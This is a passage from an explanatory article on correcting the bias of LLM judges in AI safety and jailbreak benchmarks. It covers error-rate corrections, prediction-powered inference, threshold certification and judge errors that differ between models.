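But the error rates can't have held on the benchmark's own replies. With a false-alarm rate of 37.9%, the evaluator should label 37.9% of replies unsafe even when the models are perfectly safe. It labelled 11.08% unsafe without jailbreaks and 18.65% with them, which the correction turns into −59% and −42%. The most successful category of attack averaged 35.7%, still below 37.9%. As long as the evaluator did better than chance, its average false-alarm rate on the attacked replies was at most 18.65%, about half the published rate.

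The most likely explanation is that the human-labelled replies were harder to judge than the benchmark's replies as a whole. They came from 15 prompts and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 prompts and a panel of eight models. A labelled set with fewer plain refusals, for example, would produce a higher false-alarm rate.

A negative estimate is therefore a useful warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that looks for similar points in different reviews, and replaces negative estimates with zero. This does little harm in that case because the judge's false-alarm rate was only 3.2%. On the MLCommons data, the same replacement would give a violation rate of zero both with and without jailbreaks, and hide the mismatch.

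### Grading against a reference system

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the reported rates as precise. They grade each model by dividing its reported rate by that of a fixed reference model, hoping that errors common to both will partly cancel. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", one from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a reported rate of 0.1% or less.

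If a judge has no false alarms and misses the same share of violations on both models, the ratio of the reported rates equals the true ratio. False alarms raise both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels a shared false-alarm rate, but the remaining difference is only J times the true one.

Suppose the reference model breaks the rules 10% of the time and a second model 40% of the time. The true ratio is 4, so the second model should get "Poor". If the evaluator has the published miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is low enough to fit the benchmark's results, the measured rates would be 17% and 39%. Their ratio is 2.3, so the second model would get "Fair". With the published false-alarm rate instead, the measured rates would be 42% and 56%, and the second model would get "Good". The models would still be ranked correctly in both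 cases, provided that the evaluator's error rates are the same for both models.

The benchmark's headline figure is the 7.57-point rise in unsafe replies under attack. False alarms cancel out of this difference only if they are equally common with and without jailbreaks, and Maple and colleagues say that replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the false-alarm rate was seven or eight points higher on those replies, that alone could account for most of the rise. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluator's errors may vary between models, attacks and conditions.

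### The uncertainty of a corrected score

The two error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected score. For n judged replies, with n₀ safe and n₁ harmful replies in a separate labelled set, Lee and colleagues give

variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² m(1 − m)/n₁] / (1 − m − f)²

Judging more replies reduces only the first term. When harmful replies are rare, the second term usually dominates, so the tester gains most from labelling more safe replies.

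In the earlier example, the reported rate was 45% from 1,000 replies. If people label another 200 chosen at random, about 31 will be harmful and 169 safe. The 95% interval for the corrected rate then runs from 0% to about 31%. If the tester ignored the judge and just counted the harmful replies among the 200, the interval would be about 11% to 21%.

Correcting a weak judge's score can give a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction helps, assuming unlimited judged replies. If both of the judge's error rates are 10%, the correction beats the human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, which is more typical of a safety test, both error rates would have to be around 4% or lower. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough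 for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval data.

With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the false-alarm rate on one dataset from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

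### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) takes a different approach that needs neither error rate. People label a random sample of the replies under test. The tester measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate on that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on the remaining replies:

p = judge's rate on the unlabelled replies − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled replies)

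Suppose the film judge flags 38% of 10,000 new replies. In a random sample of 200 more, it flags 76 and people flag 60, a difference of eight percentage points. Subtracting that from 38% gives an estimate of 30%. This method is unbiased however bad the judge is, because it measures the judge's net error directly. It also avoids dividing by J, so a judge at chance adds noise but doesn't make the estimate impossible.

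A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. For a useless judge, the best λ is zero, which leaves only the human labels.

The margins below are for a true rate of 30%, with 200 labelled replies and 10,000 judged ones.

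| Method | 95% margin, both error rates 20% | 95% margin, both error rates 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Standard correction | ±9.4 | ±3.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.2 | ±3.2 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±5.3 | ±3.1 |

With the weaker judge, 10,000 verdicts improve even the best method's estimate only as much as about 90 more human labels would. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the standard correction in this setting when the sample is large. The standard correction uses the labelled replies only to estimate the error rates and ignores how many of them were harmful.

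This advantage depends on the labelled replies being a random sample of the ones under test. Suppose the film website reused an old labelled set in which half the replies revealed the ending. The judge would make as many misses as false alarms in that set, so the tester would subtract nothing and report 38%. The standard correction would still give 30%, because it assumes only that the judge has the same error rates on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer the standard correction for that reason.

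### Certifying that a model is below a limit

Sometimes a tester only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the standard correction into a hypothesis test for this. The null hypothesis is that the model is over the limit, and the tester certifies the model only if the judge reports a failure rate so low that a model over the limit would rarely get it.

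First, the tester converts the limit a into the rate that the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit, L = f + a(1 − m − f). If the limit is 10% and both error rates are 10%, L is 18%. The tester then lowers the cut-off to allow for sampling error in the reported rate and in the two estimated error rates:

cut-off = L − 1.645 × √[L(1 − L)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + a² m(1 − m)/n₁]

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of certifying a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged replies and 200 labelled ones, of which 180 are safe, the cut-off is about 14.5%, or 5.6% after correction. A model therefore needs a corrected rate well below the 10% limit to pass. With 2,000 labelled replies in the same proportions, a corrected rate of 8.4% would be enough.

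The 5% is approximate because the proof by Feng and colleagues includes an extra error term, which shrinks as the samples grow. They warn that the approximation may be poor with very few labels or when failures are rare. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, where a developer hopes to certify that failures are rare.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety data, the test kept false certifications under control, and with a good judge it certified safe models more often than a test using human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues defend their method by arguing that explicit error rates show testers what kind of judge the evaluation needs. They also say testers must choose the judge using separate data, because reusing the labelled set can raise the chance of a false certification.

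### Multiplying by the share of correct flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit of jailbreak judges against human labels, uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. For the film judge, 24 of 38 flags were right, so the corrected rate is 38% × 24/38, or 24%.

The true rate is 30%. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but doesn't add the six missed replies, so the result is p(1 − m) instead of p. The study couldn't add the misses because people labelled only flagged outputs. If the precision comes from a random sample of the same model's flags, the result is still a useful estimate of a lower bound on the true rate.

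To find the judge's misses, people can also label some of the replies it cleared. In the film example, 6 of the 62 cleared replies revealed the ending, which adds the missing six points. But finding rare misses this way takes many labels. If people check 200 of 9,500 cleared replies and find nothing harmful, up to about 140 could still be harmful at the usual 95% bound.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so a value measured on one model can't be reused for another, even if the judge's error rates are the same on both. The earlier judge, with error rates of 10%, has a precision of 90% on a model whose replies are half harmful. On a model with only 5% harmful replies, it flags 14% of replies as harmful, with a precision of 32%. Multiplying that 14% by the first model's precision gives 12.6%, two and a half times the true 5%. Multiplying the first model's reported 50% by the second model's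 precision gives 16%, although the true rate is 50%.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

Each correction assumes that what the tester learned about the judge's errors from the labelled replies also holds for the models being compared. Labelling a random sample of replies from every model meets this assumption, but it takes more labelling than measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the result. Reusing the result fails if the judge errs more often on one model's style of reply.

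Suppose model A is safer than model B, but its replies set off more false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful replies | 10% | 15% |
| Judge's miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Reported rate | 27.0% | 17.8% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 25.9% | 15.0% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The raw scores put the models in the wrong order, and correcting both with B's error rates widens the false gap from 9 points to 11. If the judge is better than chance, a shared correction can't change the ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number.

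Even if A's false-alarm rate were 10% instead of 20%, A's reported rate would be 18.0%, still just above B's. This smaller gap between the models' false-alarm rates would be hard to detect. With 100 labelled safe replies from each model, a tester would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 430 labelled safe replies per model.

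Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If a tester corrects model A with model B's error rates, A's score is wrong by

[(1 − p_A)(f_A − f_B) − p_A(m_A − m_B)] / (1 − m_B − f_B)

A weak judge makes this worse, because the denominator is small. Fiedler also found a real reversal, in a test of how often two models answered biology questions correctly. Mistral Large judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the right answer. Its J was .38 for Qwen 2.5 but only .09 for Gemma 3, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

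| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Standard correction, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Standard correction, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error in the raw comparison from 17.5 points to 37.8, and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead. Using a second judge gave almost the same overestimate, but both results relied on the same labelled questions, so one unlucky sample may explain both.

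Comparing the judge's J on the two models would have given a clear warning in biology, but this check isn't reliable. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9 points. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each jailbreak method.

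The human labels also have to be independent of the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, which, according to the paper, could have pulled their labels towards it. If that happens, the measured error rates are too low, and corrections based on them remove too little of the bias. The judge also came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, but its net error was almost the same on that model's items (−4.1 points) as on the others (−3.9), which is some evidence against favouritism.
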